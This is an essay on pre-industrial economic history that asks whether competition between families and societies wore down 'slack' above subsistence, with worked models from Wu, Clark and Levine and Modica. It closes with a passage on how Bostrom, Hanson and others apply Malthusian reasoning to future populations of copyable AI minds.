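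Historians disagree about whether late marriage made north-western Europe richer in practice. De Moor and Van Zanden (2009) argue in *Girl power* that it helped the countries around the North Sea. From the twelfth century, the Church taught that a marriage needed the couple's consent but not their parents'. After the Black Death, young women could also earn good wages away from home. Janne Heyndericx of Zeeland told a committee in 1505 that she and her fiancé had kept putting off their wedding, and that she had gone to work when her mother and stepfather stopped supporting her. De Moor and Van Zanden argue that people who spent years earning before they married had more reason to invest in schooling and training, and that a society full of wage earners developed better markets.

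Dennison and Ogilvie reject this. After adjusting for period, type of place and method, they find that women married significantly later in eleven countries than in England, and all eleven industrialised after England. They also rank 33 societies by how closely each fits the whole pattern, including small households. Belgium comes first, Austria second and the Netherlands fourteenth. England ties for eighth with Bohemia, a poor country where serfdom lasted until 1781. English women also began to marry earlier just as England's economy was growing fastest.

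This is strong evidence against the claim that late marriage was the key to economic growth, but weaker evidence against the Malthusian claim that late marriage raised subsistence income. Subsistence income also depends on the death rate, which these comparisons leave out. Poverty can also delay marriage when couples have to save for a home. Measuring the effect of late marriage on wages would require comparing places with similar death rates but different marriage customs.

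### Disease and war

More deaths can raise income for the same reason that fewer births can. *The Three Horsemen of Riches* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2013) argues that this happened in Europe after the Black Death, and that higher incomes caused many of the extra deaths.

Plague survivors spent part of their higher wages on manufactured goods, mostly made in towns, so the towns grew. Towns were so unhealthy that more people died there than were born. Richer subjects also paid more tax, and early modern states typically spent about 80 percent of their revenue on war. Between 1500 and 1800, the great powers were at war with one another in nine years out of ten. Armies killed mostly by spreading disease, and merchants spread it too.

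If the death rate rises with income over some range, a population can have more than one equilibrium. In an invented example, the birth rate is 35 per thousand people a year at every income.

| Income | Deaths per thousand | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 35 | Steady |
| 1.2 | 33 | Grows, so income falls |
| 1.4 | 35 | Steady, but any disturbance moves it away |
| 1.6 | 37 | Shrinks, so income rises |
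| 1.8 | 35 | Steady |
| 2.0 | 33 | Grows, so income falls |

A plague that raises income from 1.0 to 1.3 has no permanent effect, because the population grows back. If a plague raises income to 1.5, income continues to rise to 1.8 and stays there. Voigtländer and Voth think the Black Death was large enough to do this. They calibrate a model of this kind and find that it can account for Europe's permanently higher incomes in 1700 without any technical progress. Angus Maddison estimates that Western European incomes rose by 30 percent between 1500 and 1700.

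China also suffered from plague, but Voigtländer and Voth argue that it stayed at its old equilibrium because its cities were healthier and a unified empire fought fewer wars. That explanation works less well within Europe. Italy had large, unhealthy cities and many wars, yet its workers lost most of what they had gained. Even for England, the argument depends on which wage series one uses. Voigtländer and Voth use Gregory Clark's series, in which wages mostly stayed above their pre-plague level. In Bouscasse and colleagues' series, the daily wage had fallen back to its 1300 level by 1630, which should not have happened if the gain was permanent.

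### Bread and flowers

So far, we have treated income as a single quantity and assumed that more of it always means more children. But people buy many different things, and some raise population growth far more than others. Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, divides goods into bread, which feeds people, and flowers, which they merely enjoy. He measures how luxurious a good is by dividing the extra enjoyment from a little more of it by the extra population growth. By this measure, beef is a luxury compared with potatoes, but not compared with diamonds.

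In a simple version of the model, each person spends a share s of their effort on bread and the rest on luxuries. A is productivity in making bread and B is productivity in making luxuries. Crowding lowers both by the same factor, k, which gets smaller as the population grows:

bread per head = s · A · k

luxuries per head = (1 − s) · B · k

If people need 1 unit of bread each to replace themselves, the population grows or shrinks until s · A · k = 1. Dividing the second equation by the first then gives

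luxuries per head = ((1 − s)/s) · (B/A)

The table below starts with 100 people, s = 0.8, and both productivities equal to 1. As in the first worked example, half of output depends on land, so k is proportional to the square root of land per person.

| Change | Luxuries per head in the long run | Population in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 100 |
| Luxury productivity doubles | 0.50 | 100 |
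| Bread productivity doubles | 0.125 | 400 |
| Share of effort spent on bread falls to 0.6 | 0.67 | 56 |

Better techniques for making luxuries leave everyone permanently better off, because the population does not grow in response. If people instead get better at making bread, the population grows and crowds the land, which makes luxuries harder to produce as well. The four hundred people in the third row produce twice as many luxuries in total as the original hundred, but each has half as many.

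In the last row, people become richer simply by wanting more luxuries. At first they give up food to get them, so bread per head falls from 1 to 0.75 while luxuries rise to 0.5. Deaths then exceed births, and as the population shrinks, those who remain have more land each. Bread returns to 1, and luxuries rise to 0.67. This gain depends on some people dying for lack of bread and others never being born, which leaves the population 44% smaller. Because population adjusts slowly, several generations would live on less bread than they needed before their descendants had both the bread and the luxuries.

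DeLong uses a similar formula, in which income per person is roughly the necessities people need to replace themselves, divided by s, the share of output that goes to necessities. Income is 1.25 times this requirement when s = 0.8 and 1.67 times when s = 0.6. Late marriage and disease raise the requirement, while a taste for luxuries raises the multiple. He counts the upper class itself as a luxury because its consumption contributes little to the size of the population.

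*Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) builds a similar model with two goods, bread and circuses, in which circuses have no effect on population. Wu, who co-wrote that paper, treats the ordinary Malthusian model as the special case in which people enjoy goods exactly in proportion to how much those goods contribute to population growth.

A luxury in this sense can still help an individual compete, so it is not always slack. In Wu's example, flowers may help a young man win a wife and have children, but they don't increase the total population because another suitor loses. A man who stopped buying them might leave no descendants. Such spending can therefore be common even where individuals compete intensely.

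The result also depends on the assumption that crowding affects both goods equally. Singing and resting need hardly any land, so for them k drops out of the second equation and each person has (1 − s) · B. Doubling bread productivity then quadruples the population without reducing anyone's singing. Wu makes the assumption to keep the model simple and says that dropping it would help his case.

### What the new crops did

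Europeans brought potatoes and maize back from the Americas. Potatoes produce a lot of food from little land, and Wu cites an estimate that they account for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900. Wu cites another estimate that maize accounts for 18 percent of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910 but had no significant effect on economic growth. Ireland's population grew on potatoes but remained extremely poor. Tea, coffee and sugar became cheap enough for ordinary people in the same centuries. By contrast, they had made the English better off by the end of the eighteenth century, by as much as a 16 percent rise in income would have. Enslaved people grew much of the sugar, and that figure does not count the harm to them.

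Wages support the same conclusion. In the second half of the eighteenth century, a day's wage bought 7 kilograms of grain in both southern England and Vienna. But the English wage was worth 8.3 grams of silver and the Viennese wage only 3. If cloth, metalware and other traded goods cost about the same amount of silver in both places, English workers could buy nearly three times as many of them, a difference that doesn't show up when wages are compared only in grain.

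Wu has also tested the idea on English birth and death rates in the three centuries before 1800. Population growth rose a lot when wages could buy more grain, but hardly at all when they could buy more meat and other pasture products. Barley and oats, the cheapest grains, accounted for almost the whole effect, though they were only about a tenth of the economy. This result may be too neat. Wheat was a major food, so it is odd that cheaper wheat had so little effect. Grain prices also tend to move together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

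### Rome, Song China and the first farmers

Wu thinks the two-sector model explains why some ancient societies were rich. By one estimate, income per person in Roman Italy around AD 150 was $1,400 a year in 1990 prices, compared with about $450 in most ancient societies. Song China may have reached $1,500 in the eleventh century. He argues that secure property and large markets helped manufacturing more than farming in both places, so people had more luxuries relative to food.

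The model alone does not easily explain a gap that large. If a typical ancient society spent 80 percent of its effort on necessities, 450 dollars would consist of 360 dollars' worth of necessities and 90 of luxuries. Roman Italians eating the same amount would then have had 1,040 dollars' worth of luxuries, more than eleven times as much. If Italy put the same share of its effort into food, its productivity in luxuries, relative to bread, must also have been more than eleven times as high. Tribute from the provinces must have paid for some of the difference, slow population adjustment may explain some of it, and the estimate itself may well be too high.

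The fall of Rome is better evidence for Wu. The population shrank, so in the ordinary model the survivors should have become richer. Instead, trade and manufacturing collapsed. Copper pollution fell to a seventh of its Roman peak, and even wealthy people struggled to afford the tiled roofs that poor Roman peasants had once had. In the ordinary model, a fall in productivity in every sector could also lower living standards temporarily, but they should then have recovered as the population fell. In Wu's model, they can stay low for as long as manufacturing stays depressed.

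Wu compares the sources of tax revenue under two Chinese dynasties. The Song government collected two-thirds of its revenue from commerce and industry, while the Ming government (1368–1644) collected 84 percent from farming. These figures suggest a large shift away from manufacturing, but they could exaggerate it, since governments tax what they are able to collect from and the Ming founder distrusted money and trade.

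Farming should have had the opposite effect from Roman markets, because it mainly raised food productivity. In the formula, a tenfold rise in bread productivity cuts luxuries per head to a tenth. Wu cites evidence that early farmers had less leisure than foragers, a less varied diet and more frequent famines. Meat and variety can count as luxuries, so their loss fits the model well. The loss of leisure fits less well, because rest needs no land and crowding alone would not reduce it. People must have begun to spend a larger share of their time on food. Farming also changed disease and birth spacing, so the shift to farming can't show that this model is right.

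### Why did luxuries not keep increasing?

If population growth does not absorb luxuries, living standards should have risen whenever luxury productivity grew faster than bread productivity. Ordinary people in 1800 should then have had far more luxuries than the first farmers. Wu considers this a serious puzzle that Malthus never noticed.

Wu gives several reasons to expect productivity to grow faster in luxuries than in farming. Nature limits improvements in farming more than improvements in crafts. A craftsman can keep a new technique secret and profit from it, while a farmer with a better crop gains little beyond his own fields. Adam Smith also observed that manufacturing allows more division of labour than farming. And if making luxuries takes less land, population growth favours luxury production even without new techniques.

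Even a small difference in growth rates adds up over thousands of years. Wu runs a simulation in which bread productivity grows by 0.5 percent a decade and luxury productivity by 1 percent. After ten thousand years, luxury productivity has risen more than 140-fold relative to bread productivity, and luxuries per head have risen by the same factor. Average living standards rise about tenfold, since luxuries are only part of what people value. Ordinary people do not seem to have seen gains like these before 1800.

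Wu considers and rejects three explanations. The first is that people might have evolved to live on what had once been luxuries, as some northern Europeans did with milk, but evolution is slow and can't turn cloth or pottery into food. The second is that both kinds of productivity might grow at the same rate, as a mathematical result about economies with constant returns to scale implies under certain conditions, but he sees no reason why those conditions should hold. The third is that people may want luxuries mainly to have more than their neighbours, so that having more of them makes nobody happier overall. Wu replies that the poor lacked actual goods, and a theory about satisfaction does not explain why.

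Dutta and colleagues doubt that there was a long stagnation to explain. Newer estimates show that living standards varied much more before 1800 than economists used to think. Wu himself cites estimates that income per person doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and nearly tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500, although Italy and Spain stagnated or declined.

The evidence for stagnation is also much better for necessities than for luxuries. DeLong's *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging* estimates that world population grew by about 0.08 percent a year between 3000 BC and AD 1500, while a well-fed preindustrial population would have grown by 1.4 percent or more. Skeletons from the period are about four inches shorter than they would have been with good childhood diets. DeLong is confident that people remained short of necessities, but he declines to estimate the value of luxuries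 and culture, or the harm done by elites who, he says, took a third of the crops and crafts.

Ordinary people could have gained a good deal that nobody has measured, because skeletons can't show whether they had better songs, brighter cloth or more comfortable houses. Luxuries per head would quadruple in ten thousand years if luxury productivity grew only about 0.14 percent a decade faster than bread productivity. The historical record is too limited to rule that out. But English labourers in 1800 were far too poor for a 140-fold increase to be believable. Something therefore kept luxuries from growing much faster than bread, or kept most of the gains from reaching ordinary people. Wu attributes this to group selection, in which societies rich in food kept sending migrants and invaders into societies rich in luxuries.

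## Did competition between families and societies wear slack down?

Competition could also reduce slack within a single society if frugal families raised more children than festive ones and those children kept their parents' habits.

### What wills show about families

English wills from around 1600 usually list a man's surviving children as well as his property. Clark and Hamilton (2006), in *Survival of the Richest*, compared numbers of children with wealth in wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. England's population was growing slowly, so the average man left only slightly more than one surviving son, while the richest left about two. There were not enough good farms and businesses for all the sons of the rich, and many had to take humbler work than their fathers.

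In *A Farewell to Alms*, Clark argues that these sons took their parents' habits with them. In his account, the descendants of thrifty, hard-working people replaced poor families that died out over the centuries, until thrift and hard work were common in every class. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, he says that this process favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of economically successful people. He also asks whether the growth of large towns, where many people died young, might have reversed the process in the seventeenth century.

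Clark's evidence that people changed includes falling interest rates and murder rates. Impatient people lend only at high interest, and investors in English land earned 10 percent a year or more in the thirteenth century but only 4 or 5 percent by 1800. Homicides fell from around 20 a year per 100,000 people to one or two. But most of the fall in interest rates seems to have come before 1500, and lenders also accept less interest when courts protect their property better. Murder became rarer in the Netherlands and Scandinavia too, and stronger governments that suppressed feuds could explain the decline without any change in who had children.

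Critics such as Deirdre McCloskey object that a rich family's advantages fade within a few generations. If children inherit two-fifths of their parents' difference from the average, through genes or upbringing, great-grandchildren keep only about 6 percent of it. This doesn't refute Clark, because a small change in every generation can add up across a population.

In an invented example, the richer half of men leave twice as many children as the poorer half, and wealth and patience have a correlation of 0.3. With the same rate of inheritance, each generation is about 0.03 standard deviations more patient than the one before. (About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Over the twenty generations between 1250 and 1800, this adds up to 0.64 standard deviations, enough to make the average person in 1800 more patient than nearly three-quarters of the people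 of 1250.

That result assumes that children resemble the average of their parents' generation, which rises over time, in the habits they don't get from their own parents. If they instead learn those habits from churches, masters and customs whose standards stay the same, the gains don't accumulate, and the total never exceeds about 0.05 standard deviations. Clark's thesis therefore depends on where people got those habits, which we can't learn from wills.

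De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, dispute the finding about rich men as well. Elites were more likely than other people to stay single or have no children. Accounting for this, they find that elites reproduced no faster than the poor, and that the middle classes reproduced fastest. Bourgeois habits could still have spread this way, but not because the richest people had the most descendants.

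Even if Clark is right about who had more children, slack may not have shrunk. He uses wills to compare rich men with poor men, and a rich man could afford both more children and more feasts. To show that competition reduced slack, we would need to compare equally wealthy families and find that the more frugal ones left more surviving children.

The timing also fits poorly. The number of days a farm labourer needed to work roughly doubled between the middle of the fifteenth century and 1616. That is only about six generations, and in the example patience would rise by 0.2 standard deviations over that time. The cost of food is a much simpler explanation for the extra work.

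### Migrants and their techniques

Migrants can spread customs and techniques between societies without having more children than their neighbours. Wu imagines many identical villages that produce bread and flowers, one of which discovers a better way to grow flowers. People move there until crowding makes it no better than anywhere else. Its inhabitants then have more flowers than their neighbours but less bread, so deaths exceed births, and newcomers keep making up the difference. The newcomers know only the old way of growing flowers. If the old way replaces the new one in proportion to their numbers, the village gradually loses its advantage in growing flowers.

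A village that gets better at producing bread, by contrast, becomes crowded and short of flowers, so people leave and take the new technique with them. Bread techniques therefore spread further than flower techniques, even if nobody prefers bread and no village attacks another.

The size of the effect follows from a short derivation. Let D be the logarithm of the village's lead in flower productivity and b the share of spending that goes to flowers. If people are equally well off everywhere, the logarithm of bread per head must be lower in this village by b · D. With g again measuring how strongly population growth responds to income, natural decrease leaves room each decade for

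migrants, as a share of the village = g · b · D

Their techniques reduce the lead by that share of D, or g · b · D² a decade. If flower growing improves by a fraction r a decade, the lead stops growing when the two are equal, which gives

D = √(r / (g · b))

If r = 0.005, b = 0.5 and g = 0.065, the English estimate, the village's lead stops growing at 48 percent, and migrants make up only 1.3 percent of its population each decade. Without migrants, the lead would keep growing.

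Wu tests the argument by adding migration to his simulation, in which luxury productivity grows half a percentage point a decade faster than bread productivity. The simulated world has 100 regions on a square grid, with random ups and downs in each. People move to better-off neighbouring regions, with roughly 1 percent moving each year if the region next door is twice as rich. When the migrants' techniques replace those of their hosts, the tenfold rise in living standards disappears. Even if only 0.1 percent a year move to a region twice as rich, there is no upward trend.

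Such a small bias is enough because regions that exchange fewer people grow further apart. The gap between them then gives people a stronger reason to move, and the migrants' techniques differ more from those of their hosts. In a version with two villages, the largest growth advantage that luxuries can have without living standards rising is

0.39 · (b · g)^(1/3) · (v²)^(2/3)

where v is the typical size of random changes in luxury productivity. Because of the cube root, a much weaker response of population to income reduces this limit only moderately. Wu's example uses yearly values of 0.1 for g and 0.02 for v, and gives a limit of about 0.78 percent a decade.

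But that value of g is about fifteen times the English estimate of 0.0065 a year. With the English value, the limit is 0.31 percent a decade, below the 0.5-point advantage that luxuries have in Wu's simulation. The simulation uses a g about three times the English estimate, and in it selection can hold back an advantage of up to about one point. If the cube-root rule applies there too, the English value would lower that maximum to roughly 0.7 points, which is still above 0.5. Wu's main result may therefore hold, but by a smaller margin than he suggests.

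It matters more whether migrants' techniques displace better ones. That could happen after an invasion. Europeans, for instance, forgot how to make Roman waterproof cement after the empire fell and relearned it only in the thirteenth century. Peaceful migrants, however, are more likely to learn from their hosts. When Wu lets people adopt only techniques better than their own, living standards in the simulation rise for about 20,000 years before leveling off. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so in this version people would have been getting richer ever since.

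Wu's best evidence for biased migration comes from towns. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths exceeded births in the towns of northern Europe by 0.33 percent of their population a year, but they still grew by 0.32 percent a year because people moved in from the countryside. This fits the model, but disease would have made deaths exceed births in towns anyway. And a farmer's son who moved to London generally learned a London trade, so his arrival did not make Londoners worse at making cloth or clocks.

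The model also doesn't fully account for the rich societies that Wu wants to explain. In the simulation with migration, people in the richest region are always less than twice as well off as people in the poorest, but Wu cites estimates that Roman Italy had about three times the income of most ancient societies.

Wu calls his theory a tautology. He defines luxuries as goods that benefit individuals at the expense of the group's growth, so competition between groups must work against them. The definition doesn't determine how quickly competition removes them, and if it does so slowly, slack could last for thousands of years.

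Wu also points out that migration can't suppress a luxury that only one culture wants. Almost anyone would move for better food or housing, but few outsiders would move to a village because it holds a magnificent feast for its own saint. He uses this to explain why preindustrial cultures were so varied even though most people were poor. A local feast could still make a village easier to conquer, however.

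### Conquest and free resources

The economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica think that institutions have spread mostly through conflict, since rich societies have rarely welcomed their poorer neighbours. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, build a model of this with four main assumptions:

1. On each plot of land, people settle into an arrangement that nobody can improve on by changing only their own behaviour. Many arrangements can last, because people can shun anyone who breaks the rules.
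2. Plots join together in societies. Some societies try to expand and others do not.
3. A society's risk of losing land depends on how its state power, meaning its ability to win conflicts, compares with its rivals'. A much weaker rival has almost no chance.
4. A plot that a society loses goes through a period of disorder before it settles into a new arrangement, which may not be the conqueror's.

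They prove that if there are many plots of land and upsets are rare enough, the world spends nearly all its time under one expansionary society, the kind whose arrangement produces the most state power. A society that only defends itself never recovers the land it loses, so its rivals eventually take everything. Any society can fall with enough bad luck. Barbarian armies may bring down an empire, but they rarely create anything lasting, and after some disorder another strong society takes over.

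State power comes from free resources, meaning the output left after a society has paid for subsistence, for incentives to work and for the elite's own consumption. In their simplest case, which Levine and Modica (2012), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies*, also use, there are no incentive payments or elites, so

free resources = total output − (people × what each needs to survive)

The table applies this formula to the economy from the first worked example after its productivity doubled. Each worker needs 1 unit to survive.

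| Workers | Total output | Needed for survival | Free resources | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 4 |
| 400 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 2 |
| 900 | 1,200 | 900 | 300 | 1.33 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 1 |

Conflict favours a country with 400 workers over one with 100 or 1,600. The country with 1,600 has the most people, but it has nothing to spend on an army, and its farmers would starve if they left their fields to fight. Output per person is highest in the country with 100, but that country has too few people to produce a large surplus.

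The economy in the worked example settled at the same point without any wars, with workers earning exactly 1 and landowners collecting 400 in rent. In this case, Levine and Modica's theory gives the same population as Malthus's, although they present it as a rejection of his. The two theories differ mainly in what "subsistence" describes. Levine and Modica mean that average income, including the elite's, should be above what people need to survive, but their theory does not require ordinary workers to have more than that.

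With other assumptions about crowding, better technology can either raise or lower output per person in the strongest society. In every case, conflict selects for the largest total surplus, and welfare rises only if it happens to rise with that surplus.

Levine and Modica illustrate how maximising free resources differs from maximising welfare with a model in which nobody can see how hard anyone works. Workers are best off when they keep everything they produce and nobody punishes them for failing to produce, but then the state gets nothing. To maximise free resources, the state punishes every failure and pays only enough to keep people working. If the punishment is harsh enough, the state pays nothing, which Levine and Modica compare to slavery. Workers can still get higher pay if it raises output by more than it costs. Nineteenth-century British workers, for instance, were stronger because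 they ate roast beef.

The theory is even less favourable to elite luxury. If one king spends his revenue on soldiers and another spends as much on palaces, the first should eventually take the second's land. In Levine and Modica's example, families choosing between jewellery and swords would choose jewellery if left alone, but a society that makes them choose swords is more likely to survive. However, jewellery that its owners can turn into swords in wartime counts as state power, so a king who could melt down church plate to pay his troops had kept some of the resources spent on it.

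The same exception could protect some leisure. When people take a day off, the state loses whatever it could have taken from that day's work, so the theory implies that the strongest society would allow little more rest than people need to work well. But farmers with spare time can also train and fight without going hungry, so a kingdom could use their holidays for military service when it needed soldiers and leave them free otherwise. In 1363, Edward III ordered Englishmen to practise archery on feast days instead of playing football.

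*Anti-Malthus* supports its mathematics mostly with short historical examples. Levine and Modica (2021), in *State power and conflict driven evolution*, a chapter of *The Handbook of Historical Economics*, compare their predictions with more data. In China, India and Europe, a single state dominated its region about 37 percent of the time over roughly two thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. Dominance by one state was common in China, rare in Europe and, by their count, unknown in India. They explain the periods without a dominant state by the strength of outsiders who could attack the region but were hard to attack back, such as the Mongols in the desert, the Afghans in the mountains and the English across the sea.

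They also find that modern wars without outside intervention usually ended in four or five years, while those with it could last for decades or longer. But a long war gives outsiders more time to join, so intervention may not have made those wars longer. Their other test is the fall of China's Qing dynasty, which survived many failed rebellions and then collapsed suddenly, as the model predicts.

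These tests support the idea that one power tends to win unless outsiders interfere. They provide much less evidence that winners spent less on enjoyment, because none of them measures free resources or compares rulers who built palaces with equally rich rulers who did not.

Ancient China is a more direct example. In the fourth century BC, the minister Shang Yang punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment in the kingdom of Qin. As Wu recounts, Qin later defeated all six of its rivals and united China in 221 BC. But the dynasty collapsed within fifteen years. The milder Han dynasty that followed lightened taxes and labour service, and governed China for most of the next four centuries.

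### How farmers replaced foragers

The spread of farming is the strongest case of competition making people's lives worse. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses it as an example of a major change that nobody chose. Farmers could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win when growing populations led them to fight foragers for land. Foragers had to leave, die or start farming. Even if most of them had preferred their old life, they had no way to get everyone else to agree to keep it.

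A simplified version of Levine and Modica's model shows why people who were worse off could win. Suppose each person needs 1 unit to survive. A valley can support ten foragers who produce 3 units each, or a hundred farmers who produce 2 each. The foragers have 20 units to spare in total and the farmers have 100, so the farmers have five times as much to use for fighting, even though each farmer is poorer than each forager.

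If foragers had learned to farm, they would have multiplied as quickly as the farmers and kept their land. Wu therefore infers from the genetic traces of early farmers that the farmers themselves moved. Ancient DNA has since confirmed this for much of Europe, where most of the ancestry of early farmers came from around the Aegean Sea. In Britain, Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) compared the DNA of 67 people from the farming period with that of six earlier foragers, and found little sign that the island's foragers had contributed to the later population. But in western Asia, several genetically distinct groups of foragers took up farming where they already lived.

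DNA can't show how far farmers replaced foragers by violence and how far by outnumbering them, but it can help show how the change affected people's health. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) used skeletons and DNA from the same individuals to compare their actual heights with those their genes would predict. Relative to these predictions, early European farmers were about four centimetres shorter than the foragers before them, which suggests poorer food or more disease in childhood.

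The replacement was still very slow. Farming moved across Europe at about a kilometre a year on average, and reached Britain about a thousand years after it reached the nearest parts of the continent. Farmers probably had less free time than foragers, but they kept putting effort into things they valued. Farmers in Britain were building large tombs and earthworks within a few centuries of arriving, and their descendants raised the great stones of Stonehenge around 2500 BC.

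Those descendants then lost most of Britain themselves. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2018) found that newcomers from the continent replaced about 90 percent of the island's ancestry within a few hundred years. Disease may have killed many of the earlier people, and nobody knows whether the effort they put into dragging enormous stones across the country for monuments made any difference. The newcomers may not have been more practical, since they went on using Stonehenge and buried some of their dead near it with gold ornaments.

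### Why selection was slow

Competition between societies could clearly favour those with less slack and still change very little, because large societies seldom replaced one another. In the example at the beginning, a kingdom that spent a tenth of wages on temples had 324 workers and its neighbour without temples had 400. If each kingdom's chance of winning a war is proportional to its size, the one without temples wins 55 percent of the time.

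Suppose one kingdom in ten starts without temples. Kingdoms fight in pairs, and the loser adopts the winner's customs. It then takes 22 rounds of war before most kingdoms have no temples. Levine and Modica think societies usually take hundreds of years to fall. With one round every two centuries, 22 rounds would take 4,400 years, most of the time between the first states and 1800. If the larger kingdom always won, three rounds would be enough. Levine and Modica's main theorem applies when upsets are very rare, but the history of war suggests they were fairly common.

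Small groups fought more often. Wu cites a 1995 study of the Mae Enga in Papua New Guinea, whom he calls hunter-gatherers although they farm sweet potatoes. Five of fourteen groups there disappeared in fifty years. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who carried out the study, still concluded that a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. When a group broke up, many of its members survived and joined other groups.

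Distance and natural defences kept many societies out of these contests. The Himalayas separated India from China, and the sea protected England and Japan. Levine and Modica suggest that protected places should have a wider range of customs, both good and bad, because inefficient arrangements there are less likely to lead to conquest. Diplomacy could also protect a society. Austria and France could each have conquered the small Kingdom of Sardinia, but each found it useful as a buffer against the other.

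Imitation could spread luxury or reduce it. The kings of Zhao, another of the Chinese states that Qin defeated, replaced long robes with trousers so that their men could fight on horseback like the nomads. But conquerors also took up the pleasures of the people they conquered. The nomadic Khitans occupied part of northern China, developed manufacturing and lived at peace with the Song for more than 120 years. The Jurchens conquered them, adopted a similar way of life and then fell to the Mongols. The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun thought that luxury typically softened ruling families within about three generations.

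In the kingdoms example, this kind of imitation is enough to keep selection from eliminating temples. If one temple-free kingdom in ten starts building temples between wars, the number of temple-free kingdoms slowly falls, even though they win most of their wars against kingdoms with temples. An expensive taste can therefore be common even if it makes defeat more likely, as long as people acquire it faster than war eliminates it.

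Tastes also did not depend on which families had children. Children learned songs, feasts and stories from neighbours and priests as well as from their parents, so a family's customs did not disappear when the family died out. Monks and nuns took vows of celibacy, but monasteries lasted in England for more than nine hundred years by recruiting from outside. Henry VIII closed them and sold much of their land to pay for wars with France and Scotland.

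## What have writers on AI inferred from this history?

Human societies took centuries to replace one another, which gave feasts, songs and temples time to spread. But AI systems might copy themselves in minutes, and if many competed for hardware, energy and income, their numbers could grow until each earned only enough to keep running. Several writers have asked whether anything people value would survive in such a population.

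Writers on AI draw different conclusions depending largely on whether they think the things people valued for their own sake survived because competition left slack or because those things served a function. If they served a function, such as helping people cooperate, competing AI systems might develop something similar for the same reason.

### Is the present an exception?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the preindustrial world as roughly Malthusian, with most people living on incomes that "just barely allowed them to survive" and raise two children. Incomes have risen far above that level only in the last two centuries, because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom treats this period of higher incomes as an exception that could end if there are minds that are easy to copy.

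Bostrom (2009) had already argued that Malthus would eventually be proved right about human beings too, if present circumstances never changed. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control. The average Hutterite woman had nine children, so the sect kept growing even though many members left. If half the children left, those who stayed would still outnumber their parents by more than two to one. Even a group that only doubled each generation would grow from 1 percent of a population to a majority in seven generations, if everyone else exactly replaced themselves.

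Bostrom uses this history as evidence, but subsistence was not always as harsh as he makes it sound. If Malthusian conditions returned, incomes could settle well above the physical minimum, as they did in England around 1400.

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks the present is a rare period of wealth, which he calls a dreamtime. In Assadi's restatement of his argument, a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, so income per person must eventually stop rising, and population can then catch up. Growth of 2 percent a year would multiply the economy by about 10^86 in ten thousand years. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to yield a million times as much as the whole world economy does now.

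When Econlib (2009) discussed Hanson's argument, one reader asked how Hanson could be sure that the universe was finite. An infinite universe would not help much, because nobody can travel faster than light. A commenter in *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that the volume people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, its annual growth rate is about 3/t, or 1 percent after 300 years and 0.1 percent after 3,000, so a population that kept growing by 1 percent a year would eventually outgrow it.

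But limits on wealth don't force anyone to have more children. A reply to Hanson on Econlib argues that less fertile families need not die out. Their share of the population shrinks, but their number stays the same if each generation replaces itself. Families who live on wages could fall below replacement, because population growth lowers everyone's wages, including those of families who had few children. Families who own land are safe as long as they can keep it, because rents rise as the population grows.

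*Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, another reply to Hanson, offered six possible escapes from a Malthusian future as the start of a list. It warned that people who call an outcome inevitable should keep asking whether they have thought of every way it might not happen.

Hanson expects the first AI systems able to replace human workers to be ems, his term for software copies of particular human brains. An employer who wanted another good engineer could copy an existing one, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Hanson does not find this prospect especially grim, because he thinks poor people can have lives well worth living. Scott Alexander writes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) that he thinks Hanson is crazy.

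The preindustrial record gives some support to Hanson's claim that poor lives can be good. The Ju/'hoansi told stories by firelight, and villagers sang and danced in winter, even though they owned very little. But they had this time because more work would have produced hardly any more food. An em who could always earn more by working another hour would have no such time unless rest made it a better worker. Hanson uses the history mainly as evidence about incomes, and his claim about poor lives concerns life with very little slack, so it doesn't depend on how much slack survived.

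### Who would receive the income?

Bostrom's book also considers what would happen to humans if machines could do every job cheaply, and compares humans to horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars did their work for less than it cost to feed them.

As *Superintelligence 17* summarises the argument, human wages would fall to about the price of a machine that can do the same work, perhaps below what a person needs to live. All income would go to the owners of capital, which would include the AI systems. This assumes governments protect property well and regulate little. These owners would then be like the landowners of a Malthusian economy, with plenty of slack however little everyone else earned.

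The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the reading group quotes as a dissenter, expects very rich people to employ many others as something like personal servants. Preindustrial landowners spent their rents this way. These jobs would support people only if the rich preferred human servants to equally capable and much cheaper machines. Some would, as some people today pay more for handmade furniture, but nobody knows how many.

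Bostrom expects a common fund that supports every new mind to mostly increase the number of minds, just as rents spread evenly over a whole population would mostly increase the number of people.

Suppose a fund pays out 1,000 units a year, a mind needs 1 unit a year to run, and 100 minds share the money equally. Each receives 10 units. Anyone who makes a copy gains a relative, while everyone's share shrinks to support it, so the population could grow to 1,000 minds with 1 unit each. If each founder and its copies must instead live on the founder's original 10 units, a founder who makes nine copies reduces its own line to subsistence, while founders who make none still receive 10 units each.

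The second rule preserves slack as long as someone enforces it. Both the thousand poor minds in the first case and the poor lines in the second would want to abolish it. Preindustrial landowners spent part of their rents on armed men to guard against the same threat.

### Would play and art still be useful?

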